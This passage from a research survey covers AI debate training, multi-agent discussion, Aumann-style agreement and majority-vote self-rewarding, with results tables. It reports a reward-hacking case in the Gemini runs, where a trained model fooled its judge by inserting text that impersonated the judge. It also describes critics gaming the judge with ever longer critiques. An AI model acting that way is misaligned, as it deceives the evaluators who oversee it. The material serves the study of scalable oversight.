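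The successful critique was right that the formula fails, but it miscalculated the correct number of steps as 4. Reaching the first arm takes one step and reaching the second takes four more on average, so the correct number is 5. The formula gives 6, so the judge reached the right verdict from a faulty calculation. On another question, where even the strongest critic could not find a failing input, favouring the most damaging critiques lowered proposal accuracy.

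Arcadia Alignment considers it unsettled whether training the critic helps. Strengthening the critic puts more weight on a few critiques, which makes the estimates noisier, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. The ordinary critic may also have been good enough for these questions, leaving little room for improvement. A stronger critic might become useful only once the proposer has learned to beat an ordinary one. Best-of-n also chooses only from what a model already writes, so it cannot show what happens when a model learns a new trick and uses it on every question.

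A follow-up comment on the study compared two ways of using extra critiques. Averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, probably because it made each solution's score less noisy. Searching the same number of critiques for the most damaging one helped little more than averaging did, except on programming questions with rebuttals.

### The Gemini training runs

Kenton and colleagues' training runs with Gemini are the best evidence so far that debate can improve a model's own answers. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. On its own, the judge got about 66% of similar problems right. The trained model's accuracy started slightly below that but soon exceeded it.

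Without a critic, the model's accuracy rose and then fell, while its reward kept rising. The model had learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting comments that appeared to come from the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions did this. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and proposal accuracy levelled off instead of falling. The best accuracy on problems held back from training was:

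| Training method | Best proposal accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge and trained critic | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers. The two-point gain is modest and comes from four debate runs and three runs without a critic. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% chance that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that their method overstates the certainty because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They consider the stability more important. On tasks without known answers, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that gets worse after its peak is hard to use safely.

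Having two solutions compete was not enough to produce this benefit. In another experiment, the judge compared two of the model's solutions to the same problem and rewarded the one it preferred, with no arguments from either side. The model learned to fool the judge even faster than when the judge scored one solution at a time.

The researchers could not tell from a flat win rate whether the proposer and critic were still learning, so they matched each version of the proposer against slightly earlier and later critics, and each version of the critic against slightly earlier and later proposers. The proposer improved until about 40% of the way through training, when accuracy on the held-back problems also levelled off. The critic improved only until about 25%. The rise in accuracy before then shows that the proposer was making progress and not just moving around a cycle, as players do in the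 disc game.

The contest was uneven even though the proposer and critic shared one set of weights, because the critic could adapt its attack to a finished solution while the proposer had to prepare for any attack. In early runs without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, and proposal accuracy collapsed. Limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words prevented this, though it may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think that, without a restriction like this, critics will usually learn to fool the judge.

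The difference a − b between the judge's acceptance rates for correct and incorrect proposals may explain why proposals in the Qwen runs kept improving under similar attacks. A judge who rejects some correct proposals can still favour correctness overall, but one who rejects almost everything accepts right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate. Neither group reported these rates in enough detail to test this explanation.

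Even in the successful runs, many critiques were poor. To test whether the model could do better, Kenton and colleagues trained the critic with known answers, using solutions from a model that did not change. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. Convincing a judge whose verdicts were noisy or hard to change may have been harder than recognising mistakes.

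Whether a rebuttal helped also depended on the judge. With the standard judge, a rebuttal by the proposer gave no advantage. The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. With this weaker judge, debate with a rebuttal did best, followed by debate without one and then training without a critic. With the rebuttal, proposal accuracy nearly matched that of ordinary debate under the standard judge, even though the critic often invented quotations and the proposer answered with accusations in capital letters.

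### Conflicting evidence about fixed critics

In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that critics that did not learn worked no better than no critic, and concluded that training both sides is essential. This conflicts with Arcadia Alignment's result, where an untrained critic provided nearly all the benefit.

With best-of-n, the critic sees solutions that the proposer would ordinarily write. During training, however, the proposer can discover a trick such as impersonating the judge and use it on nearly every problem, and a fixed critic may fail to expose it. This could explain the conflicting results, but the models, tasks and judges also differed, and the report on the Gemini runs gives few details about the fixed critics. A direct test would train proposers against fixed and learning critics under otherwise identical conditions.

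In *Does the Competitive Component of Adversarial Self-Play Improve Legal Reasoning?*, Kim (2026) attempted a controlled comparison of training with and without an opponent. One model wrote legal arguments and received a reward if they survived attacks by a recent copy of itself. Another had similar training without the opponent. In a blind comparison of their arguments, each model won 32 times, with two ties.

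This result is too imprecise to show that competition makes no difference. With 64 decided comparisons, it is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 38% to 62%. In an earlier test on 18 cases, the model trained with an opponent appeared 29% better at withstanding attacks, but the advantage disappeared when Kim added 11 more cases.

The reward was also flawed. It depended on whether the arguments cited the same legal authorities as a model answer. A competent opponent cites the law that supports the other side, so its attacks had almost no effect on the score. The rewards therefore contained little information about how well an argument had withstood those attacks.

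Other attempts at debate training have failed more clearly, including Guan and Hou's attempt at prover-estimator debate. The successful runs all used questions with known answers, so the researchers could tell when the judge was going wrong. Nobody has yet shown that training debaters improves answers on the open-ended tasks where people would most need the help.

### Do debaters know when they are evenly matched?

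Debating models seem to be poor at recognising when they and their opponents are evenly matched. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 debates in each of four settings, using ten models and six policy questions. Each debater made three speeches and estimated its chance of winning after each one. It could read its opponent's speeches from earlier rounds, but not from the current one.

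In three of the settings, each model faced an identical copy of itself and knew its opponent was equally capable. One side of a question may be easier to defend, but the two sides' chances of winning must add up to 100%, so accurate estimates would average 50%.

| Setting | Average estimate after first speech | Average estimate after last speech | Debates where both ended above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
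| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Identical copies | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Identical copies, told that the odds were exactly even | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Identical copies, estimates visible to both | 63.5% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

Models that knew their opponent was equally capable still put their chance of winning above 50% on average. When they were told outright that the odds were 50%, their average estimate started there but still rose during the debate. Reading the opponent's arguments should not, on average, make both sides more confident of winning the same debate. The models seem to have given more weight to their own arguments than to equally good ones from the other side.

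Not every model was overconfident at the start. After its first speech against a copy of itself, Gemini 2.0 Flash put its chance of winning at 43% on average, while a small DeepSeek model put its chance at 77%. Prasad and Nguyen note that college debaters in an earlier study put their chances at 65% on average, about the same as the models facing copies. The debaters' estimates varied much more, though.

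This overconfidence doesn't directly distort the training signal, because the program calculates the baseline from actual rewards, not from the debaters' predictions. It would matter if the rules let debaters concede, stop early or declare a draw. Two equal debaters who both expect to win have no reason to do any of these, even when further argument would give the judge no new information.

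## When models discuss a question until they agree, is their agreement evidence?

Unlike debaters competing for a judge's verdict, trained models that discuss a question together have no reason to keep disagreeing. Each model answers alone, reads the others' answers and reasoning, and then answers again, usually for two to five rounds. A program takes a majority vote at the end or stops the discussion as soon as all the models agree. The discussion isn't used to train the models, so the question is whether an answer deserves more trust when three models agree on it than when one model gives it.

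### Why honest reasoners end up agreeing

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two people with the same prior cannot have common knowledge that they hold different probabilities for an event. A prior is the set of probabilities a person holds before seeing any evidence. Something is common knowledge when both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Suppose Alice gives rain a 70% chance and Bob, who started from the same prior, gives it 40%. Each can infer from the other's number that there is evidence they haven't seen, so at least one of them still has something to learn from the other while their numbers differ.

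*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) turned this into a conversation in which two people take turns stating their probabilities and updating on what they hear. If each person could have made only a finite number of different observations, the conversation always ends in agreement. But for any number n, there is an example in which the two repeat the same conflicting probabilities for n − 1 steps and agree only at step n.

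The agreement may also leave information unused. Suppose Alice sees one of two fair coins, Bob sees the other, and the question is whether the coins match. Whatever Alice sees, Bob's coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, so she puts the probability of a match at 1/2. Bob says 1/2 for the same reason. Neither has any reason to change their answer, because each would have said 1/2 however the coins had landed. If they had told each other what they saw, both would have known the answer. This example meets a general condition for common knowledge of agreement that Lehrer and Samet give in *Agreeing to agree*. Part of the condition is that both people commonly know that neither can tell whether the event occurred.

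Such cases are rare in a mathematical sense. If each coin lands heads 51% of the time, Alice says 51% after seeing heads and 49% after seeing tails, so Bob can tell which she saw. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that, with probability 1, people who exchange estimates reach in one step the answer they would have reached by sharing their evidence directly. But this depends on exact numbers. If Alice and Bob round to the nearest 10%, both say 50% again and neither learns the other's coin. A language model that reports only its chosen answer reveals even less about its belief, although it can state its evidence directly in its written reasoning.

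People can also agree while they still have something to learn from each other. A LessWrong review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* gives the example of a coin that is equally likely to be one that lands heads 90% of the time or one that lands heads 10% of the time. Alice and Bob watch separate tosses, and both see heads. Each now thinks there is a 90% chance that the coin is biased towards heads, so they agree before they speak. When they compare numbers, each learns that the other saw heads too, and both should move to 0.81/0.82, or about 98.8%. If they had watched the same toss, they should have stayed at 90%, so the value of their agreement depends on whether their evidence was separate.

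In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) construct a conversation in which the first four stated probabilities are 1/4 and the next two are 3/4. The first reveals nothing. The listener learns from each later 1/4 that the speaker has not seen something that would have settled the question, until only one possibility is left and both people move to 3/4. A program that stopped at the first agreement would have recorded 1/4. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also prove that almost any sequence of stated probabilities can occur between two perfectly rational people, as long as nobody contradicts a claim of certainty, so the numbers in a transcript can't show whether a discussion was reasonable.

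Unlike Alice and Bob, copies of one language model have no separate observations to pool. They read the same question and have the same weights, so their first answers differ only because the program samples their words at random. One copy may still find an argument that another missed.

### A model in which discussion leaves accuracy unchanged

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, offer a simple model of such a discussion:

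1. Each agent (one copy of the model) starts with a count for every possible answer. Its chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total.
2. All the agents answer.
3. For every answer it sees, including its own, each agent adds one to that answer's count. Then the agents answer again.

This works much like Pólya's urn, a standard example in probability theory, in which someone draws a ball and puts it back with another of the same colour.

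Suppose there are three agents and two possible answers, and each agent starts with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one. Each is then 60% likely to answer correctly. After one round, the possible results are:

| Right answers in the first round | Chance | Each agent's new belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 6/8 = 75% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 5/8 = 62.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4/8 = 50% |
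| 0 | 6.4% | 3/8 = 37.5% |

The new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, average exactly 60%. Choi and colleagues prove that in every round the expected next belief equals the current one, which makes the process a martingale. Discussion makes some groups more accurate and others less so, and the two effects cancel.

Agreement becomes more common anyway. In this example, the first answers are unanimous 28% of the time, and 77% of those are right. After one round of discussion, the answers are unanimous 31% of the time, and 75% of those are right, so unanimous wrong answers rise from 6.4% of cases to 7.8%. The accuracy of a majority vote falls slightly, from 64.8% to 64.2%, because the agents have seen the same answers and are more likely to make the same mistake.

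The proof assumes that each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it listens to, including itself. This fails if one agent has a 90% belief in the right answer and two others have 30%. If each agent's starting counts add up to ten, the strong agent's expected belief falls to 81% after one round and the others' rises to 35%, while the group's average stays at 50%. Choi and colleagues extend their result to unequal agents by tracking a measure for the whole group instead of each agent's belief.

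The update rule is a more serious restriction, because every answer adds one to the count, whether it is backed by a proof or just a guess. The model therefore assumes that good arguments have no more influence than bad ones, and only experiments can show whether real discussions work this way.

Choi and colleagues tested five copies of a model on seven sets of questions covering topics such as arithmetic, medicine and common sense. The table gives average accuracy when every agent could read all the others' answers.

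| Model | One agent | Immediate vote | Vote after two rounds | Vote after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

Most of the benefit came from having several agents vote, and discussion then reduced that benefit. The average accuracy of individual agents stayed roughly level from round to round, as the theory predicts. But on arithmetic, the Qwen agents' accuracy fell from 99% with an immediate vote to 67% after five rounds, below the 81% of a single agent. A drop that large is hard to explain if the average belief never changes, so discussion seems to have made the agents' answers to those questions worse.

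Discussion did better on professional medicine. Two rounds raised the Qwen agents' accuracy from 79.4% to 80.5%. When the agents had different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, their accuracy rose from 82.4% to 84.2%. On school mathematics, the same approach with roles such as economist and programmer lowered accuracy from 93.7% to 80.3%.

Choi and colleagues tested how much a better update rule could help by locking an agent's answer as soon as it was right. This raised the Qwen average after five rounds from about 71% to 83%. The method can't be used in practice because it requires the correct answers, but it shows that agents often reached the right answer and then abandoned it. A practical substitute let agents keep any answer that matched the previous majority. It scored 76.3% after two rounds, just below an immediate vote.

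### Confidence that tracks the truth

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the counting model but has each agent state its confidence, which determines how much its answer adds to the counts. If confident answers are right more often than hesitant ones, the expected belief in the right answer rises.

In the three-agent example, suppose right answers add 1.5 on average and wrong ones 0.5. If we treat these as fixed weights, one round raises the expected belief in the right answer from 60% to 68%. If the weights are swapped, it falls to 52%. The benefit therefore depends entirely on the link between confidence and correctness, which can't be taken for granted. Prasad and Nguyen's debaters, for example, grew more confident on both sides of the same debate.

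Zhu and colleagues trained their models to strengthen this link. Each agent rated its confidence from 0 to 10, and reinforcement learning rewarded high ratings for correct answers and low ratings for wrong ones. It also rewarded correct answers after discussion, so that agents would learn to use each other's ratings.

A second change made the agents' starting answers more varied by sampling ten and choosing five that included as many different answers as possible. With Qwen2.5-7B, at least one starting answer was right on 91% of questions, up from 79%. In the theory, this improves the starting point but does not make beliefs drift towards the truth during the discussion.

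With both changes, discussion beat an immediate vote by 0.2 to 7.1 percentage points in all 16 combinations of two models and eight tests. Some of this gain could have come from the extra training alone. But similar training without a reward for accurate confidence gave lower scores in 15 of the 16 combinations, so the confidence ratings probably helped.

Even ordinary discussion slightly outperformed voting on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where it raised Llama's accuracy from 29.0% to 31.6%. Zhu and colleagues found that discussion tended to help more on harder tests, where the first answers varied more. But across individual questions, this variety barely correlated with the benefit of discussion (0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama).

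### What a consensus leaves out

Another objection is that looking only at agreement leaves out the points on which the models differ. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) prove that an ideal judge who sees only the points of agreement can never do better than one who sees the whole discussion, and does worse if the disagreements would sometimes have reversed the verdict.

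For example, suppose two models check a solution that is equally likely to be right or wrong. They agree on a point that is twice as likely to come up if the solution is right. One of them also reports that a step fails, and such a report is ten times as likely if the solution is wrong. A judge who hears both points should put the odds at 2 to 10, a 17% chance that the solution is right. If the models stop mentioning the disputed step to reach a consensus, the judge hears only the first point and puts the chance at 67%.

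The proof applies to a judge who weighs every message correctly. A real judge might decide better without seeing a disputed point if the objection to it is wrong but persuasive. So whether models should filter out their disagreements depends on who can evaluate them better, the models or the judge.

Chen and colleagues tested pairs of different models on finding mistakes in AI-written answers. The models tended to make different mistakes, so choosing perfectly between their judgements would have removed between 18% and 77% of the better model's errors. Discussion aimed at consensus fell far short of that. It helped when the two models were about equally good. Otherwise, the pair scored close to the average of the two, because the stronger model often gave up a correct judgement.

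A collaborative format did better, and was the only one of the three tested that outperformed the stronger model on average. The models had to supply evidence the other had missed, back their claims with quotations that software checked, and point out possible weaknesses in their own arguments. They could leave a disagreement for the judge to settle. The format changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from leaving disagreements unresolved.

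Competitive debate did worst in this experiment, and Chen and colleagues' theory also ranks it last. But the theory compares the worst equilibrium of competitive debate, in which the judge learns nothing from the arguments, with the best equilibria of the two cooperative formats. The ranking therefore partly reflects this choice of equilibria.

Cooperation can also fail because people dislike changing their minds. *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (Handfield, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) models two people who want true beliefs but would rather not revise the ones they have. Each argument rules out some combinations of beliefs, and anyone holding a ruled-out combination switches to the nearest one that remains. Pairs usually get closest to the truth when at least one person's arguments keep forcing someone to change beliefs. But each person may gain by avoiding such arguments, and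 the discussion can reach a deadlock before false positions are ruled out. Making both people care more about the truth sometimes makes the pair less accurate. If people occasionally accept invalid arguments, a long discussion can also lead them away from the truth.

### Unanimous and wrong

In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how often models agree on a wrong answer after discussion. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B independently answered ten-option questions from eight subjects, then discussed each question for three rounds. By the end, they were unanimous on 4,020 of 4,158 questions, and 586 of those answers were wrong.

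The models were much more likely to end up agreeing on a wrong answer when they had disagreed at first. Of the 1,963 questions on which their first answers differed, 469 (23.9%) ended in a unanimous wrong answer, compared with 117 (5.3%) of the 2,195 questions on which they agreed from the start.

| Subject | Ended unanimously wrong after initial disagreement | Ended unanimously wrong after initial agreement |
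|---|---|---|
| Law | 34.8% | 16.6% |
| Psychology | 33.3% | 9.5% |
| Health | 31.7% | 8.0% |
| Economics | 25.9% | 5.2% |
| Engineering | 24.0% | 4.6% |
| Chemistry | 19.1% | 2.9% |
| Physics | 16.0% | 2.4% |
| Mathematics | 12.1% | 1.0% |

Models are more likely to agree at once on easy questions, so part of the difference must come from difficulty, but the difference is still useful. The final answers alone aren't enough to tell the two groups of questions apart, but a program can easily save the first answers too.

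Many systems stop a discussion at the first unanimous answer. Among questions that reached a unanimous answer before the final round, that answer was correct 94.9% of the time in mathematics but only 67.9% in law. Still, a majority vote was more accurate after discussion than without it, unlike in most of Choi and colleagues' tests. This may be because the discussions were between three different models, which may know different things.

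The models also gave a probability for every option, and these probabilities contained information that the unanimous answer did not. Wang and colleagues averaged them across the three models. Using questions with known answers, they set a threshold low enough that the right option would pass it about 95% of the time. On new questions, they kept every option that passed and sent the question to a person if more than one remained. This sent 81.9% of the unanimous wrong answers to a person, along with 31.9% of the unanimous right ones. Simply flagging every answer with an average probability below 95% worked about as well, catching 79.4% of the wrong answers and flagging 26.8% of the right ones.

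Neither rule is dependable in every subject. In law, the first method flagged 97.5% of the wrong answers but also 95.9% of the right ones, so it barely distinguished between them. In mathematics, it caught only 11.4% of the wrong answers.

### How much is a third opinion worth?

More rounds of thinking might change answers even without discussion. To separate this effect from that of discussion, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, compared groups of three copies of a model that read each other's answers with groups in which each copy reconsidered alone for the same number of rounds. They used three small models, each with about eight to ten billion parameters, and 2,400 questions about knowledge, values and safety. They ran 600 of the questions for twelve rounds.

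By round twelve, 94% to 99% of the groups that started divided were unanimous, compared with about 36% of the groups whose copies each reconsidered alone. Almost all of the extra agreement therefore came from reading the other copies' messages.

Among groups of three that began with a two-to-one split and were unanimous after three rounds, 73% to 83% settled on the majority's initial answer. The figure would have been 67% if each group had adopted the answer of a randomly chosen member. Discussion overturned some majorities, but it improved accuracy over an immediate vote by only 1.2 percentage points for Qwen and Gemma. For Llama, the gain was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Unanimous wrong answers were between 3.1 and 7.4 percentage points more common after discussion than among copies that reconsidered alone.

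Batra and colleagues also estimated how many independent opinions the three copies were worth. If ρ is the correlation between the copies' being right on the same question, the number is

3 / (1 + 2ρ).

Three copies count as 3 independent opinions if they make mistakes independently, and as 1 if they are always right or wrong together. On questions that had divided them at the start, the copies counted as between 1.02 and 1.07 independent opinions after twelve rounds of discussion, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when they reconsidered alone.

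Suppose three copies of a model each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be right. If the copies' errors are independent, a unanimous answer is right 93% of the time. If the copies always succeed or fail together, it is right 70% of the time, and the second and third answers add no information.

The copies also responded to each other's reasoning, not just to the number of votes for each answer. Batra and colleagues showed a Qwen copy either another copy's answer or that copy's reasoning without the answer. Seeing only the answer multiplied the odds of switching to that answer by about 1.8, while seeing only the reasoning multiplied them by about 3.7. This is evidence against a theory in which every answer has the same influence. But the small gains in accuracy suggest that persuasive reasoning was only slightly more likely to be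 right.

Much of this influence took effect before the listener wrote anything. When the researchers made Qwen copies answer immediately after reading the others' messages, 65% of the changes the copies would later make already appeared in those answers. The figure was 22% for changes made while reconsidering alone. The reasoning in the transcript may therefore often justify a switch the copy had already made, so readers can't rely on it as an independent check.

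### The same answer for different reasons

Models can also agree on an answer while giving incompatible reasons. *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) describes three agents that all correctly recommend atropine for a dangerously slow heartbeat, but each gives a different mechanism for how it works, so at least two of the explanations must be wrong.

Wang and Yang compared the reasoning of agents that chose the same answer, using two sets of about 500 medical questions. After one round of discussion, the rate of contradictions that software found between matching steps fell from 10.4% to 3.5% on one set and from 14.4% to 5.4% on the other. The agents therefore appeared to agree more, but their reasoning had become slightly less similar, a combination Wang and Yang call the consistency illusion.

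The evidence for fewer contradictions is weak. After discussion, the comparison left out about 15% of the questions because no two agents had chosen the same answer. If all of those count as contradictory, agents that had talked contradicted each other more than agents that hadn't. The loss of similarity is more robust on the open-ended questions, but it is not necessarily bad, because two different sound arguments support an answer more than the same argument made twice.

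Wang and Yang then required each agent to tie its claims to a named medical fact and to say whether it agreed with specific claims made by the others. Under these rules, discussion raised the similarity of the agents' reasoning from 0.84 to 0.91, where 1 means the same content. Agents that copied each other's facts would also score higher, so the increase doesn't show whether they checked one another's reasoning or only repeated it.

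## What happens when agreement itself is rewarded?

The models in those discussions had finished training, so a wrong consensus led to one wrong answer but didn't change their weights. Some training methods reward answers that match the consensus. A model answers the same question several times, a program finds the most common answer, and each answer that matches it earns a point. The method needs no answer key, which makes it attractive for questions that nobody can grade.

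### One role writes problems, the other solves them

Majority rewards often appear in proposer-solver self-play, where one role writes problems and the other solves them. (A proposer in a debate offers an answer, but this one writes the question.) When a program can work out the right answer, for example by running code, the solver can earn its reward for being correct. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, did without any such check. They started with two copies of one model and repeated four steps:

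1. The proposer writes mathematics problems, and the solver answers each one ten times.
2. The proposer earns 1 − 2|s − ½| for each problem, where s is the share of answers that match the most common one. This is highest when half of them match and zero when they all do. Problems worded like others in the same batch earn less.
3. The trained proposer writes 8,000 problems. The program keeps those on which between three and seven of the ten answers match the most common one.
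4. The solver trains on these problems and earns 1 for giving the answer that won the vote, and 0 otherwise.

The proposer generates problems that split the solver's answers, and the solver is trained to agree with itself, so new problems keep supplying varied rewards. But the solver's majority answer is less reliable when its answers are split. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the share of correct labels in R-Zero fell from 79% to 63%. The average mathematics score of a 4-billion-parameter model rose from 42.6 to 49.1 over three rounds, then dropped to 46.5 in the fourth. A 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after the first round.

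### Eight samples, five of them wrong

Suppose a model answers a problem eight times, giving 12 five times and the correct answer, 15, three times. If each answer earns a reward of 1 for matching the majority and 0 otherwise, the average reward is 5/8. Subtracting that average gives each 12 an advantage of +0.375 and each 15 an advantage of −0.625, so the update makes the wrong answer more likely.

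He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out how far this can go. If training fully optimised the reward, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the previous version, it would multiply the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). A real update goes only part of the way. If each one doubles the odds, the example continues like this:

| Updates | Odds of 12 against 15 | Chance of answering 12 | Chance that all eight samples say 12 |
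|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 to 3 | 62.5% | 2% |
| 1 | 10 to 3 | 77% | 12% |
| 2 | 20 to 3 | 87% | 33% |
| 3 | 40 to 3 | 93% | 56% |
| 5 | 160 to 3 | 98% | 86% |

Once all eight samples give the answer 12, their rewards are identical, so the problem adds nothing to the update. The model now receives the highest possible reward for a wrong answer, and every number in the table would be the same if 12 were correct.

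He and colleagues prove that the model converges on its initial majority answer, right or wrong, as long as the majority never changes. With eight samples per vote, it can change. At the start of the example, the right answer would win 14% of fresh votes and tie another 21%, so a few lucky votes could shift training toward it. Such reversals seem to be uncommon in practice. When He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, using a related reward for confidence, the model's preferred answer switched between right and wrong on only three.

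For three samples and two possible answers, Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, calculates the average push towards the right answer as

p(1 − p)(2p − 1),

where p is the model's probability of giving that answer. The answer game had the same formula with q, the chance that the judge sides with the truth, in place of the last p. Here the model's own votes replace the judge, so training moves towards the truth only on problems that the model already gets right more than half the time.

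### Why wrong votes do little harm at first

Majority rewards nevertheless work surprisingly well for a while. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites a model whose majority answers went from 66.4% to 85.2% correct on a set of mathematics problems, an increase that strengthening each problem's existing majority could not have produced.

One reason is that a wrong majority answer still produces mostly correct rewards. Suppose all eight samples are wrong and the most common answer has only two votes. The other six samples correctly earn zero. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes a run in which only 37% of the majority answers were right at the start, but 92% of the rewards were correct.

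A second reason, according to Wilson and colleagues, is that all the problems in a batch change the same weights. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own rewards accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. If the wrong votes push the weights in unrelated directions, they largely cancel, while the correct ones add up. After correcting for the noise of small batches, the researchers found that across five models, updates based on majority votes pointed in nearly the same direction as updates based on true answers. For one model, the combined update favoured the right answer on 82% of 76 problems where the majority vote was wrong.

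Errors in the reward stop canceling out when they share a pattern. Reversing up to 30% of the true rewards at random preserved the direction of the update, but reversing the same share by a fixed rule, which picked the longest correct answers and the shortest wrong ones, ruined it. Even without such a rule, training on true answers gave better final results.

Over a longer run, the model can learn to give the same wrong answer in every sample. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model's reasoning reached 68.4 grams of sugar on one problem and the correct formula on another, but its final answer to both was 0. It received full reward because all its samples gave 0.

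Ding explains why training on more problems can make this worse. With N problems, each gets only 1/N of the training, so the model is slow to settle on separate answers, but every problem reinforces a general preference, such as a bias towards 0. While most problems are undecided, any small shared bias grows, and a larger N gives it more time to dominate. Removing the shared direction from a small network prevented the collapse entirely.

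This fits what He and colleagues found with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 steps, while training on 512 or more ended with rising rewards and falling accuracy. With a large set of problems, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps even under their most stable settings. This doesn't contradict the results of Wilson and colleagues, who measured the direction of individual updates, because a small shared error can build up over hundreds of updates.

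### Filtering problems before training

Most attempts to prevent collapse change the reward. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with controlling which problems enter training. One copy of Qwen3-4B-Base served as both the proposer, which wrote a Python program and an input, and the solver, which predicted what the program would print.

The strict filter ran each program twice and admitted it only if both runs worked and gave the same output. With the filter off, any proposal the software could read was admitted. The solver's reward was either 1 for matching the real output or the share of its 16 samples that gave the same answer. The proposer got a higher reward when the solver failed, judged against either the real output or the output the proposer had claimed.

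Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a small language with 15 operations on whole numbers, where every valid program has exactly one output. The table gives the final accuracy on test problems. Before training, accuracy was about 14% in Python and 53% in the small language.

| Filter | Proposer judged by | Solver rewarded for | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Real output | Correct answer | 71% | 61% |
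| On | Real output | Self-agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | Own claim | Self-agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Real output | Correct answer | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Own claim | Correct answer | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Real output | Self-agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Own claim | Self-agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

With the filter on, training was stable under every combination of rewards, including those in which the solver got no feedback on whether its answers were correct. With the filter off, no reward kept training stable in Python. Solvers rewarded for self-agreement reached almost complete agreement on wrong answers within about 200 steps. Solvers rewarded for correct answers failed, according to Pu and colleagues, because the proposer filled the training set with programs whose output changed from run to run, leaving no stable answer to learn. The small language rules out such programs, and a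 reward for correct answers kept accuracy near its starting level in that language even without the filter.

Pu and colleagues conclude that the filter matters more than the reward. But the filter brings in outside information because it runs the programs, and it is unlikely to work as well on questions where nobody can mechanically check that a definite answer exists.

When the filter let through 5% of the bad programs, the gap between the solver's self-agreement and its accuracy on training problems grew from 0.16 to 0.44, although test accuracy stayed at 67%. Test accuracy was still 65% when the filter let through 20%, but only 0.4% when it let through 40%. The average over a broader mix of tests did not show that drop, since it was still slightly above its starting value. In another run, a 5% leak that began only after 150 clean steps cut accuracy to 48%. Oddly, this later leak did more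 damage than the same leak from the start, so these figures may vary a good deal between runs.

### Why a truthful proposer can speed up collapse

Without the filter, a solver rewarded for self-agreement collapsed sooner when the proposer was judged against the real output than when it was judged against its own claims. Pu and colleagues call this the "Grounded Proposer Paradox". They argue that a proposer with access to the real output writes clean, well-defined programs, on which the solver's samples most easily converge. The solver's reward doesn't depend on the real output, so nothing steers the samples towards the right answer.

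The reward formulas also show why the pair would then stay there. If all 16 of the solver's samples give the same wrong answer, the solver receives the maximum reward for agreement, and the proposer receives its maximum because the solver has failed. When this happens on every problem, both roles have advantages of zero, so the rewards produce no update to either.

The evidence for the paradox is weaker. It comes from comparing the speed of two Python runs that both ended near zero. In the small language, the truthful proposer's run ended with higher accuracy, 38% against 18%. The paper also says that agreement is easiest on ambiguous problems, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that clean problems speed it up.

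### Falling variety

A strict filter doesn't keep the proposer generating new problems. In the run with no leak, fewer than 1% of late proposals entered the training set, and learning stalled once the solver had exhausted the stored problems. Letting in more bad programs did not help.

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, measured the loss of variety directly in a system that checks its answers by running code. The entropy, or unpredictability, of the model's word choices fell during training for models with three and seven billion parameters. It fell more slowly when the proposer stayed fixed, and the proposer's output remained more varied than the solver's. Because the rewards were based on the actual output of the code, falling variety alone does not show that a model is converging on wrong answers.

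Rewarding agreement may still limit the solutions a model can find. The trained models did better than the original ones when they had only a few attempts at a problem. With many attempts, the original models did better, though that difference was not statistically significant.

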